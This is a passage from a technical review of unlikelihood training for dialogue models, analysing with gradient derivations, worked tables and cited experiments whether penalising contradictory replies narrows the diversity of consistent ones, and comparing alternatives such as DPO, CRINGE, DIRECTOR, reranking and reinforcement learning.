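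Suppressing hostile sentences may have been easier than suppressing contradictions. He and Glass needed a search algorithm to find inputs that made the hostile sentences probable, so these sentences were seldom among the likely replies to ordinary inputs. Contradictions, however, do appear among the top candidate replies to ordinary questions, and they often share most of their words with the consistent candidates.

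## Why might penalising some replies narrow the others?

The probabilities of all possible next words add up to one, so when a contradictory word loses probability, other words must gain it. A short derivation shows that, at least in a simplified model, the probability of the most likely alternative rises by the largest proportion, which makes the consistent replies less varied. They would stay as varied as before if the probabilities of all the alternatives rose by the same proportion.

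### Where the lost probability goes

A language model first computes a raw score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose that training applies the unlikelihood penalty, $-\log(1-p_c)$, to the word $c$. Raising the logit of $c$ increases $p_c$ at the rate $p_c(1-p_c)$, while raising the logit of any other word $j$ reduces $p_c$ at the rate $p_c p_j$. By the chain rule, dividing both rates by $1-p_c$ gives the gradient of the penalty:

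$$\frac{\partial}{\partial z_c}\bigl[-\log(1-p_c)\bigr] = p_c \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\bigl[-\log(1-p_c)\bigr] = -\frac{p_c\,p_j}{1-p_c}$$

Welleck and colleagues derived the gradient of the full loss, with the likelihood term included, in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019).

Training moves each logit in the direction opposite to its gradient, so the logit of $c$ falls and every other logit rises in proportion to its word's probability. In a vocabulary of four words where $c$ has a probability of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, one step of size 1 lowers the logit of $c$ by 0.4 and raises the others by 0.2, 0.133 and 0.067. The last column of the table shows the result of deleting $c$ and rescaling the rest instead.

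| | Before | After one step | With $c$ deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised word $c$ | 0.4 | 0.276 | 0 |
| Likeliest alternative | 0.3 | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| Second alternative | 0.2 | 0.236 | 0.333 |
| Third alternative | 0.1 | 0.110 | 0.167 |
| Entropy among the alternatives (nats) | 1.011 | 0.991 | 1.011 |
| Entropy of all the words (nats) | 1.280 | 1.307 | 1.011 |

Deleting the penalised word would keep the ratios between the acceptable alternatives, so the first would stay three times as probable as the third. After the training step, it is 3.4 times as probable, and entropy among the alternatives falls slightly. But the entropy of the whole distribution rises, because the penalty lowers the favourite's probability and makes the four words more equally probable. A study that measured only total entropy would therefore report more diversity, even though the acceptable alternatives had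 become less diverse.

One step changes little, but the effect accumulates. If training repeats the step until $c$ has a probability of 1%, which takes more than 60 steps, the alternatives' shares of the remaining probability go from 50%, 33% and 17% to about 74%, 20% and 6%. By then total entropy has fallen too, to about 0.76 nats. It would have been 1.06 nats if $c$ had fallen to 1% without changing the ratios between the alternatives.

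### What the simplified model leaves out

The calculation treats each logit as a free number that training can adjust on its own. In a real network, all the logits in all contexts depend on the same parameters. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe the effect of one small training step on a different example as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log p(\cdot \mid x_o) \approx -\eta\, A(x_o)\, K(x_o, x_u)\, G(x_u)$$

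Here $\eta$ is the step size, $x_u$ is the training example and $x_o$ is the example whose predictions are of interest. $G$ is the gradient on the logits, derived above for the unlikelihood penalty. $K$ measures how strongly the network's parameters link the two examples, and $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The four-word calculation effectively assumes that $K$ links each logit only to itself.

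Training a neural network on one example also changes its predictions for similar examples. When Ren and Sutherland trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits, learning from images of a 4 also raised the probability it gave to "4" for images of a 9, because the two look alike. In a dialogue model, a penalty on "I love running" can similarly lower the probability of "I love baseball", or of a paraphrase that no one labelled. The softmax calculation doesn't account for these effects, because it only predicts where probability goes at one position in one context.

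It also leaves out the positive examples. Suppose a consistent reply has the second alternative, the word with probability 0.2, at the same position and after the same context. One step on both parts of the loss, with the mixing weight α at 1, raises that word's probability to 0.481. The most likely alternative falls from 0.3 to 0.257, instead of rising to 0.378. Likelihood training alone would reduce it further, to 0.217. In this case the main narrowing is towards the word in the positive example, and likelihood training causes most of it.

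Whether the remaining words gain or lose depends on a threshold. The combined gradient on the logit of any word other than $c$ and the positive example's word is

$$p_j\left(1 - \frac{\alpha\, p_c}{1-p_c}\right)$$

The net push on the other logits changes direction when $p_c$ equals $1/(1+\alpha)$. Below that value, likelihood training dominates and pushes them down, while above it the penalty dominates and pushes them up. The threshold is 0.5 when α is 1, but only 0.09 when α is 10, the higher setting in Sato and colleagues' yes/no experiment. *Straight to the Gradient* (2021) raises a different objection to training above the threshold, which is that the push on the correct word grows stronger as that word becomes more probable, when it ought to fade.

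In Li and colleagues' data, the positive and negative replies often come from different conversations. When they do, raising the likelihood of the positive replies and lowering the likelihood of the negative ones affect each other only through the model's shared parameters.

### When the penalised word is the favourite

As in the first row of the table, experiments have found that penalising outputs a model strongly favours can make its output more varied overall.

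In *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied unlikelihood training to mathematics. They trained one version of their models on 50,000 correct solutions to which the models assigned low probability. For a second version, they added the penalty on 50,000 wrong solutions to which the models assigned high probability, with α at only 0.0001. At the start of later reinforcement learning, the seven-billion-parameter model trained with the penalty had higher entropy than the one trained without it.

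The gain in useful variety is less clear. Mu and colleagues let each model attempt every problem 64 or 128 times and measured the share of problems with at least one correct answer. Before reinforcement learning, the penalty changed this share from 69.0% to 69.4% for the smaller model and from 80.6% to 79.1% for the larger. So the penalty spread probability more widely without consistently helping the models solve more problems. Accuracy was also sensitive to α, and tripling it reduced the smaller model's accuracy on one competition from 35.4% to 26.7%.

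The version of the loss used against repetition gives a similar result. In *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, GPT-2 used 12,787 different words when it continued Wikipedia passages by greedy decoding. With a penalty on words already in the passage, it used 14,071. A further stage, which penalised repeated sequences in the model's own output, brought the count to 14,378 but left the model's chosen words barely more probable than the alternatives late in a passage.

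Both experiments penalised outputs that the models overused. The penalty on contradictions also applies to improbable words, often including the one that creates the contradiction. Separate research has examined what happens when training makes an unlikely word even less likely.

### The squeezing effect

That research concerns preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common method. Its loss for one pair is

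$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(r^+ - r^-)\bigr)$$

where $r^+$ is the change in the log-probability of the preferred reply since the start of training, $r^-$ is the same change for the rejected reply, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. It can therefore improve while both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected one falls faster.

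To explain why this happens, Ren and Sutherland trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the probability of many kinds of reply, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected replies and answers to other questions. Under DPO, almost all of these became less probable, including the preferred replies.

The missing probability had gone to the words that the models already ranked first, a shift that Ren and Sutherland call the squeezing effect. To measure it, they fed a model each preferred reply word by word and added up the log-probability of its top-ranked next word at every position. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Ordinary likelihood training had raised the log-probability of the preferred replies by less, from −130 to −90.

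Ren and Sutherland also reproduced the effect without a language model, using a classifier with 50 classes and a softmax output. When they penalised the most likely class, the other likely classes gained most of the probability it lost. When they penalised a class with a probability of about 1 in 100,000, the most likely class gained probability and all the others lost it, even those that had been fairly likely. They prove that, for this kind of training step, the penalised class always loses probability and the most likely of the other classes always gains it. The rest only tend to lose probability, and this tendency grows stronger as the distribution becomes more peaked and the penalised class less probable.

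A further experiment supports this explanation. Ren and Sutherland first gave a model likelihood training on both the preferred and the rejected replies, so that the rejected ones were no longer improbable when DPO began. The other replies then lost probability more slowly. After four passes of DPO, this model's answers beat those of the ordinary version in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude.

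Squeezing reduces diversity because a model that puts more probability on its first choice at every position will give more similar replies each time it answers. *SPS* (2026) describes the same sharpening and a loss of diversity in reinforcement learning.

### Why the result does not carry over directly

DPO and unlikelihood training both lower the probability of unwanted words, but by steps of very different sizes. Ren and Sutherland analyse training that lowers $\log p_c$ itself. The gradient of $\log p_c$ is $1-p_c$ on the logit of $c$ and $-p_j$ on every other logit. Multiplying both by $p_c/(1-p_c)$ gives exactly the unlikelihood gradient. At a single position, the two methods therefore move the logits in the same direction and differ only in step size.

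That difference is very large for an improbable word. As $p_c$ approaches zero, so does the unlikelihood gradient, while the direct gradient on the logit of $c$ approaches 1. The table shows one step of size 1 on a word with a probability of 0.01.

| | Before | Unlikelihood penalty | Lowering log p directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised word | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.002 |
| Likeliest alternative | 0.600 | 0.601 | 0.683 |
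| Second alternative | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.253 |
| Third alternative | 0.090 | 0.090 | 0.062 |

In the right-hand column, the probability of the penalised word falls by less than 0.01, yet that of the most likely word rises by 0.083. Nearly all of that increase comes from the two other acceptable words. Unlikelihood training barely changes the distribution.

Used alone, the direct method damages the model. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) tested it as a way to make language models forget selected text. Within tens of steps, the loss exploded on text the model was meant to keep, and the output degenerated into noise. When He and Glass lowered $\log p$ for hostile replies, they avoided this outcome partly by continuing likelihood training on ordinary ones.

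DPO lies between the two. It multiplies the direct gradient by $\beta(1-a)$, where $a = \sigma(\beta(r^+ - r^-))$ approaches 1 as the two replies separate. This weight fades slowly. With β at 0.1, it starts at 0.05 and is still 0.012 after the odds between the replies have shifted by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million. It depends on the pair as a whole, not on how improbable each rejected word has become. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images and text, likewise finds that this weighting often reduces the gradient too little when the rejected reply was easy to reject from the start.

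Unlikelihood training should therefore squeeze the distribution much less than DPO when the contradictory words are already improbable. This advantage doesn't hold for likely words, because above a probability of 0.5 the unlikelihood gradient is larger than the gradient from directly minimising log-probability, and a large α scales it up further.

A consistent reply and a contradictory reply to the same context may both open with the same word, such as "I". At the probability where the likelihood term and the penalty on that word balance, they cancel completely, and no squeeze remains on the other opening words. Ren and Sutherland make the same point about DPO, and add that the cancellation fails when the contexts differ. For a dialogue model, this is a reason to use negative examples that answer the same conversation as the positive ones.

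### Weakening the push on improbable replies

If the force applied to improbable replies causes the squeezing, then reducing that force should prevent it. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested this. Their method multiplies $r^-$ in the DPO loss by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the rejected reply becomes less probable:

$$g = \sigma\bigl(50\,(s - 0.1)\bigr)$$

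Here $s$ is the geometric mean of the reply's token probabilities. The gate is 0.98 when $s$ is 0.18, 0.5 when $s$ is 0.1, and below 0.01 when $s$ is close to zero. Another version uses the reply's least probable tokens instead of the average.

The table shows results for Pythia-410M, a small language model, on 5,000 pairs of replies. In each pair, the preferred reply is more helpful or harmless than the rejected one. The figures are changes in log-probability, in nats. "Margin" is how much more the log-probability fell for the rejected replies than for the preferred ones.

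| Training | Margin | Preferred replies | Unrelated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO after likelihood training on both replies | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| Gated DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

Under ordinary DPO, unrelated replies lost more probability than the rejected ones, which fell by 26.35. With the gate, unrelated replies lost very little and preferred replies became more probable. The middle row shows Ren and Sutherland's remedy, which reduced the loss for unrelated replies but not for preferred ones.

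With the gate, preferred replies became more probable in all eight combinations of four models and two datasets. But with ordinary DPO on LLaMA-7B, their probability barely changed on one dataset and rose on the other, so pushing replies down does not always cause squeezing.

With the gate, the log-probability of rejected replies fell by only 7.31 nats, against 26.35 without it. This would be a drawback if those replies were contradictions. Mouiche and Bahi argue that a smaller margin between chosen and rejected replies can still mean better training, and judge models chose the gated versions' answers in 52% to 69% of comparisons. But this test used only 30 prompts, and they did not measure how varied the generated replies were.

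Mouiche and Bahi's result is useful for understanding unlikelihood training mainly because their gate resembles the factor $p_c/(1-p_c)$, which is already built into the unlikelihood loss. The factor acts on each word separately, while the gate gives one value to the whole reply. Their experiment makes it more plausible that a fading penalty protects other replies, but they did not train any model with the unlikelihood loss.

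### Collapse onto an unlikely word

In a network with shared parameters, lost probability can go to words that were not already likely, contrary to what the softmax calculation predicts. In *ECHO*, Li, Javanmardi and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B to rank sets of four answers about driving by the severity of their consequences. After 504 steps, the model picked the best answer in 99.5% of unseen sets. But when it wrote its own text, 96% of samples degenerated, mostly into repetitions of the meaningless token "textt", which had absorbed 89% of the probability that other words had lost.

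This differs from squeezing because the original model had scored such tokens far below its most likely ones, typically by 17 to 39 nats. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues trace the collapse to the network's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it computes its logits. Training had added nearly the same shift to this state at every position, for both good and bad answers. In the collapsing models they examined, the shift lowered the scores of both kinds of answer by 15 to 65 nats per token but changed the gap between them by less than 3, so a loss that depends only on the gap does little to correct the shift.

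Several interventions suggest that the shift helps cause the collapse. Adding it to an untrained copy of the model produced the collapse, while adding random shifts of the same size did not. Subtracting half of the shift's effect on the logits from the collapsed model reduced degenerate samples from 100% to zero on 60 test prompts.

The collapse occurred in 14 of 17 base models under a loss that scores answers by their average log-probability per token and widens the gap between scores until it reaches about 42 nats per token. Standard DPO stops at about 0.3 and did not collapse even with three times the training. SimPO, a per-token method that stops at about 2.4, collapsed only when the researchers tripled the training and updated all of the network's parameters.

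It is unclear how unlikelihood training would fare. Li, Javanmardi and colleagues count a loss as having stopped when its gradient falls to 1% of its initial strength. For a single improbable word, the unlikelihood gradient reaches that point when the word's probability has fallen a hundredfold, a drop of 4.6 nats in log-probability. This is closer to the figure for SimPO than to the figure for the loss that collapsed most readily, but the comparison is loose because those figures measure a gap between two answers rather than the fall in one word's probability.

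Unlikelihood training combines its penalty with ordinary likelihood training, which a pure ranking loss lacks. When Li, Javanmardi and colleagues added a likelihood term for the best answer, only 2% of samples degenerated after three times the usual training, although 71% of the displaced probability still went to a single rare token. None of the dialogue experiments on contradictions reported such degeneration. A smaller shift of probability towards the same tokens could still make replies more alike, but no one seems to have looked for one in those models.

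### Two other explanations

Even if unlikelihood training narrowed a model's consistent replies, the cause might be narrow positive examples rather than the penalty's gradient. A model trained on thousands of answers that follow one template, as in Sato and colleagues' yes/no experiment, would probably write in that pattern with or without the penalty. Comparing α at 0 with α at 10 cannot reveal this effect, because both models trained on the same template.

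Ren and Sutherland's results make this explanation credible. During likelihood training, their models gave increasing probability to answers belonging to other training questions. If those answers share a template, the template can spread to contexts where people's answers would vary widely. The earlier evidence from BoB's successors also fits, since changing the source of the labelled pairs changed the diversity of the wording even though the penalty remained.

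The other possibility is that the model shifts towards safe, neutral replies, such as "I'm not sure" and "That sounds nice". These contradict almost nothing, so they rarely appear among the negative examples. They are also common in conversation, and the gradient moves most of the probability removed from penalised replies to alternatives that were already likely. Li and colleagues' training data also include neutral replies as positive examples, though many of those are substantive statements about something else.

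The evidence that the penalty makes replies vaguer is mixed. In the yes/no experiment, more lists contained an unclear answer with the penalty than without it, but BoB's successors gave more informative replies with the unlikelihood objective.

An experiment with four models could separate these explanations. Two would train on templated positive examples and two on varied ones that answer the same questions. Within each pair, both models would train on the same positive examples for the same amount of time, but one would train with the unlikelihood penalty and the other without it (α = 0). Each model would then answer open questions many times, and people would sort its answers into contradictory, neutral and substantive. The two outcomes to measure would be the share of neutral answers and, separately, the diversity of the consistent, substantive ones.

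| Cause of the narrowing | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Narrow positive examples | Templated training reduces diversity even with α at 0, and varied examples restore it |
| Retreat to neutral replies | The penalty raises the share of neutral answers, while the substantive ones stay about as varied |
| Squeezing | The penalty makes substantive answers less varied, with more of them matching the α = 0 model's favourites |

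More than one cause could contribute. If "I'm not sure" was already the most likely reply, squeezing could make it even more likely, and the second and third patterns would appear together. Repeating the experiment on questions where the α = 0 model's most likely reply is a substantive answer would help distinguish squeezing from a retreat to neutral replies. Squeezing should concentrate the replies on that answer, while a retreat should still produce more neutral ones.

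## Can contradictions be reduced at a lower cost in diversity?

An ideal method would remove contradictory replies without changing the relative probabilities of the consistent ones. If "a beagle and a poodle" was half as likely as "yes, two dogs" before training, it would still be half as likely after it. Several alternatives to unlikelihood training come closer to this in principle. But few of the experiments measured diversity, and none of those on contradictions measured it among consistent replies to the same context.

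### Generating several replies and filtering them

The simplest alternative leaves the model unchanged and samples replies until a detector finds one that contradicts nothing. With a perfect detector this meets the ideal exactly, because discarding some replies doesn't alter the relative odds of the rest. If contradictions are spread evenly across contexts and make up 23% of a model's replies, finding an acceptable reply takes only 1.3 attempts on average. But in some contexts nearly every reply is a contradiction. As Arora and colleagues point out, reranking helps only if the list contains a good candidate, and Certainty measures how often it does.

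Many systems rank candidates instead of rejecting them. Arora and colleagues trained a separate classifier with 300 million parameters on DECODE and used it to choose among a chatbot's beam-search candidates. They compared this with methods that apply a classifier while the model is still writing:

| Method | Replies to DECODE prompts judged noncontradictory | F1 on ConvAI2 | Seconds per reply |
|---|---|---|---|
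| Baseline | 77.0% | 0.171 | 0.195 |
| Reranking | 87.0% | 0.171 | 0.203 |
| FUDGE | 88.0% | 0.163 | 7.347 |
| PACER | 91.5% | 0.177 | 7.561 |
| DIRECTOR | 92.1% | 0.171 | 0.190 |

FUDGE uses the classifier to reweight the ten most likely tokens at every step, and PACER also reranks the finished candidates. On this evidence, both are far too slow for live conversation.

Arora and colleagues did not measure diversity in this experiment. Ranking could reduce it more than rejection does, because a ranker always takes the top-scoring reply, and noncommittal replies easily score as safe. The unchanged F1 weakly suggests that this didn't happen on ordinary persona conversations. The ten-point gain may also be overstated, since the ranker and the classifier used to judge the replies were both trained on DECODE. When Nie and colleagues filtered BlenderBot's replies with a detector trained on DECODE,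 people still found contradictions in a quarter of them.

Oversampling can also raise diversity scores while making replies less coherent. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested SimOAP, a method that generates a large pool of candidates (1,000 with GPT-2) and selects one with automatic scores, in *Persona-Aware Alignment Framework for Personalized Dialogue Generation*. With GPT-2, its replies had an entropy of 8.47, compared with 6.45 for a prompt-tuned GPT-2, but human raters gave them only 1.39 out of 3 for coherence, compared with 2.12. Many contained random symbols, which raise entropy. The researchers say that a stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B, solved this problem, but their raters still gave SimOAP a lower coherence score with Llama (1.92) than they gave the prompt-tuned Llama (2.45).

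### Choosing replies for consistency and variety together

A selector can reward variety directly. In *TalkMatrix*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2026) generated dialogue for board-game characters, such as a historical figure known for his bravery, who may taunt the player at the start and praise a good move. Each of their 25 scenarios had six characters speaking in six situations, and a language model wrote 16 candidates for each of the 36 lines. Their program then chose all 36 lines jointly, using four scores: how well each line fitted its character, how well it fitted its situation, how much the characters differed from one another, and how much one character's lines differed between situations. It maximised the lowest score, so a gain in consistency could not make up for a collapse in variety.

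A judge model rated the finished sets from 0 to 10. Random choice scored 5.46 and joint selection 6.44. Choosing each line separately for consistency with the character scored 5.48, about the same as random choice. Removing the term for differences between characters cut the joint score to 5.36, while removing the term for consistency with the character cut it only to 6.12. Distinct-1 rose slightly, from 0.625 to 0.637, as did distinct-2, from 0.964 to 0.970.

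This is the clearest case of a system designed for both consistency and diversity and measured on both, but it provides little evidence about contradictions. Tsutsumi and Jinnai measure consistency as similarity between embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. "I love running" and "I hate running" are similar in both respects, so a high score doesn't rule out a contradiction. Joint selection requires all the lines in advance, which suits a game script better than a live chat. A version that completes one situation at a time, and so could add new situations later, scored 6.32.

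### A second output head

DIRECTOR, the last row in the table above, builds the classifier into the dialogue model. Besides the usual output layer, or head, which gives each word its probability of coming next, DIRECTOR has a second head that estimates, for every word, the probability that choosing it keeps the reply acceptable. Both heads use the same underlying network, so scoring the whole vocabulary takes almost no extra time. The model picks its next word from the combined distribution

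$$P(x_t) = \frac{1}{Z}\, P_{\text{LM}}(x_t)\, P_{\text{class}}(x_t)^{\gamma}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one and $\gamma$ sets the classifier's influence. Developers can change $\gamma$ after training, and at zero the ordinary language model returns. Unlikelihood training offers no such control, because changing α means training again.

The formula can preserve variety. Take the four-word example from the previous section, in which the contradictory word has a probability of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose the second head gives the contradictory word 0.05 and the others 0.5 each. With $\gamma$ at 1, the contradictory word falls to 6% and the alternatives rise to 47%, 31% and 16%, which keeps their ratio at 3:2:1. An unlikelihood step would have shifted that ratio towards the most likely alternative.

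In practice the second head won't score all acceptable words equally. Each labelled position trains the head's output for only one word, and the other outputs take whatever values the shared network gives them. Arora and colleagues tried pulling these untrained outputs towards 0.5, which would make the arithmetic above more realistic. This raised the share of noncontradictory replies to 94.2% and F1 to 0.173. They tested it for accuracy, but it may also help diversity.

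Joint training also changes the language model. A version with a frozen language model still reached 91.4%, with an F1 of 0.166, so most of the gain seems to come from steering the output. When Adolphs and colleagues reran DIRECTOR, it reached 94.7%, but its F1 was 0.174, compared with 0.180 for their baseline.

### Contrasting each bad word with a likely one

The CRINGE loss of Adolphs and colleagues needs no new head. Like unlikelihood training, it combines ordinary likelihood training on positive examples with a penalty on every word of the negative ones. The penalty differs in that it compares the negative word with one specific alternative. At each position, the program takes the model's $k$ most probable words, leaves out the negative word, and draws one of the rest at random in proportion to their probabilities. If $s^-$ is the logit of the negative word and $s^+$ that of the alternative,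 the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\bigl(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\bigr)$$

Each step lowers the negative word's logit and raises the alternative's by the same amount. When the negative word has probability $p_c$ and the alternative $p_j$, that amount is $p_c/(p_c+p_j)$ times the step size. A likelier alternative gets drawn more often but receives a smaller push each time. Averaged over many draws, the push on it is

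$$\frac{p_j}{S}\cdot\frac{p_c}{p_c+p_j}$$

where $S$ is the total probability of the words in the draw. The table compares this with the unlikelihood penalty for a contradictory word with a probability of 0.01, in a vocabulary of four words.

| Probability of the alternative | Rise in its logit, unlikelihood | Average rise in its logit, CRINGE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.0061 | 0.0099 |
| 0.3 | 0.0030 | 0.0098 |
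| 0.09 | 0.0009 | 0.0091 |

Equal rises leave the ratios between the words' probabilities unchanged, so when the contradictory word is improbable, CRINGE should barely disturb the balance among the top alternatives. This advantage doesn't extend to words outside the top $k$, which get no push and so become less likely relative to those inside. It also shrinks when the contradictory word is itself likely, because the pushes are then less even. If that word has a probability of 0.4 and the alternatives have 0.3 and 0.1, the larger alternative gets about twice the push of the smaller, compared with three times under unlikelihood training. Like the earlier calculations, this one ignores shared parameters.

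The sampled alternative may be no better than the word it replaces. If the penalty falls on "love" in "I love running", the program might sample "adore" and make that word more probable. Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model can already supply reasonable alternatives.

They also train in rounds. After the first round, they label the model's own replies with a classifier and add them to the training data. On DECODE prompts, the share of replies that the evaluation classifier labelled noncontradictory rose from 79.3% for the baseline to 95.3% after one round and 96.5% after two. Unlikelihood training reached 92.3%. F1 was 18.4 after each round, slightly above the baseline. In their toxicity experiment, the same classifier labelled the extra training data and judged the final model. If they did the same for contradictions, some of the second round's gain may only reflect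 a better fit to that classifier, not fewer contradictions.

Adolphs and colleagues did not measure diversity, although they report F1 partly to check that their models hadn't become safe but generic. That check uses ordinary persona conversations, so it would miss repetitive answers to the kind of prompt the training targets. Their printed examples give some reason to suspect such repetition. In reply to three abusive messages, the CRINGE model began "I'm sorry to hear that" once and "I'm sorry you feel that way" twice, while DIRECTOR's three replies each opened differently. Three examples are weak evidence, and an apology is a reasonable answer to abuse, but measuring diversity on those prompts would have settled the matter with little extra work.

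### Contrastive training with generated negatives

Li, Kong and colleagues contrast the model's internal representations of whole replies and conversations, rather than individual words as CRINGE does. Their negatives are contradictory examples from their noise generator and randomly chosen conversations. Since this part of the loss acts on representations, it doesn't directly lower any particular word's probability. The researchers did not measure diversity, so it is unknown whether this avoids making other consistent replies less likely.

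The method reduced BlenderBot's contradiction rate from 13.81% to 10.88% on ordinary dialogue. The rate fell from 42.22% to 34.85% on hard contexts, which are DECODE conversations in which a person had found something to contradict. Both results were measured with a detector trained on DECODE. When people compared 50 pairs of replies for contradictions, they preferred the new model's reply in 25.3% of judgements and the original's in 9.3%, and called the rest ties.

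On ordinary dialogue, random negatives alone cut the contradiction rate to 11.70%, about 70% of the total improvement. They helped much less on the hard contexts, where the rate fell only to 40.79%. So the generated contradictions help most in contexts where contradictions are most likely. These experiments include no unlikelihood baseline, and Adolphs and colleagues used a different detector and different training, so the two sets of results can't be ranked against each other.

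### Rewarding whole replies

Shea and Yu present offline reinforcement learning as an alternative to unlikelihood training. In offline learning, the model trains on a fixed set of replies, here about 42,000 from Persona-Chat with labels from Dialogue NLI, and generates none of its own. On the 31-candidate ranking test that Kim and colleagues used, BlenderBot 3 ranked a contradiction first in 30.6% of dialogues. Offline training reduced this to 19.9% with the GOLD weighting and 20.3% with VaRMI. With online reinforcement learning, where the model generates new replies that are scored during training, the rate was 31.2%.

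The penalty in this method is closer to unlikelihood training than Shea and Yu suggest. Both weightings multiply the gradient for each word of a contradictory reply by that word's probability. Since $p\,\nabla \log p = \nabla p$, the penalty lowers $p$ itself. The gradient of the unlikelihood penalty, $\nabla p/(1-p)$, has the same direction. The two steps are almost identical in size for a word with a probability of 0.01, but the unlikelihood step is ten times larger for a word at 0.9. Shea and Yu also set a small minimum weight to speed up training, so their penalty never falls to zero for rare words.

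The two weightings differ only in how they treat good replies. VaRMI gives every word of a good reply a weight of one, which is ordinary likelihood training. This makes VaRMI nearly the same as unlikelihood training without neutral examples, so its higher ratings for consistency and quality are slight evidence in favour of unlikelihood training. GOLD weights the words of good replies by their probability as well. If the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.5 and "beagle" 0.01, then "beagle" gets one-fiftieth of the weight of "dog" in training.

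GOLD's weighting of good replies should narrow the model towards what it already says. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025), Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues show that a variant of GOLD that uses only good examples trains for precision (the share of a model's output that is plausible) at the expense of recall (the share of plausible text that the model can produce). Shea and Yu did not measure diversity, but their users complained that the GOLD chatbot kept returning to its persona and seemed scripted, which is what low recall would look like in conversation. If low recall was the reason, it came from the weighting of good replies and not the penalty for contradictions, since VaRMI penalises contradictions in the same way.

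Online reinforcement learning has done better with newer models. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, a judge model gave each turn of a conversation a reward of 1 if it agreed with the persona and 0 otherwise. Training on this reward raised Llama 3.1 8B's score for consistency with its persona in open conversation by 58.5%. The resulting model also beat versions trained by likelihood alone and by KTO, which learns from replies marked good or bad.

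The researchers did not measure diversity, and their reward may reduce it. "That sounds nice" contradicts nothing, so it presumably earns the same reward as a detailed answer, which has more chances to contradict something. They note that, before training, Llama was less consistent than Mistral but wrote more complex replies, which suggested to them a trade-off between richness and stability. They also warn that the reward may penalise a speaker who has good reason to change their mind.

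### Preference optimisation

Li, Liu and colleagues applied DPO to persona dialogue and reported both consistency and diversity. They first used likelihood training to teach their models to select relevant persona sentences and write replies. They then used DPO, with the human reply as the preferred response and a reply the model generated without the persona as input as the rejected one.

Their ablation includes the control that most of the unlikelihood experiments lack, a model trained by likelihood on the same preferred replies.

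| Final stage of training | GPT-2, consistency | GPT-2, entropy | Llama 3.1 8B, consistency | Llama 3.1 8B, entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.521 | 6.58 | 0.641 | 7.12 |
| Likelihood training on human replies | 0.476 | 6.42 | 0.442 | 5.73 |
| DPO against persona-blind replies | 0.811 | 6.93 | 0.909 | 7.27 |

DPO made both models more consistent and their output more varied. Training on the good replies alone reduced both consistency and variety, so the gains must come from the comparison with rejected replies.

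That result doesn't carry over directly to contradictions. The rejected replies are mostly generic, not contradictory, and the model already gives them high probability. Penalising such replies tends to spread the model's probability more widely, whereas a labelled contradiction may have been improbable from the start. In addition, the consistency score adds a point for every persona sentence that a reply supports and subtracts one for every sentence it contradicts, so the score can rise because a model mentions its persona more often, even if the model contradicts itself just as much.

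Greedy decoding gives only one reply per context, so the entropy figures, like the distinct-n figures for BoB's successors, measure variety across the test set and not within a single context. The one printed conversation shows how the two could differ. The persona mentions a job in healthcare, a dog named Pedro, muffins and a love of film, and all three models trained with the full method, including one based on DialoGPT, brought up Pedro.

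DPO achieved less in *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026), where it raised a character-dialogue system's persona score by 12.5%, to 3.14, but two comparison systems scored 3.80 and 4.92. The highest-scoring system sometimes got full marks by filling a reply with the character's verbal habits and adding unrelated content. Judge models can therefore give high persona scores to caricature, which is a kind of low diversity.

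Saggar, Darling and colleagues (2025) avoided penalties altogether in *Score Before You Speak*. They replaced nouns in human replies to create flawed copies and scored each copy by its similarity to the original. They then trained a model by likelihood on both the originals and the copies, with each reply's score in the prompt. The model learns to write flawed replies when the score is low, so in use the prompt always contains the maximum score, 1.0. Human ratings of persona consistency rose from 2.58 to 2.86 out of 3. Without the scores, adding the flawed replies steadily reduced consistency. Avoiding penalties didn't guarantee diversity, however. With Llama 3.1 on ConvAI2, the method matched or beat earlier ones except on diversity.

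### Training for variety as well

Preference training need not narrow a model's replies in theory. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Preference Optimization*, start from the objective behind DPO, which rewards good replies but charges the model for moving away from its starting point, the reference model. The best possible distribution under this objective is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

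where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, $R$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the charge. Suppose every consistent reply earns a reward of 1 and every contradiction 0. With $\beta$ at 0.1, each contradiction becomes about 22,000 times less likely relative to the consistent replies, while the odds between any two consistent replies stay exactly the same.

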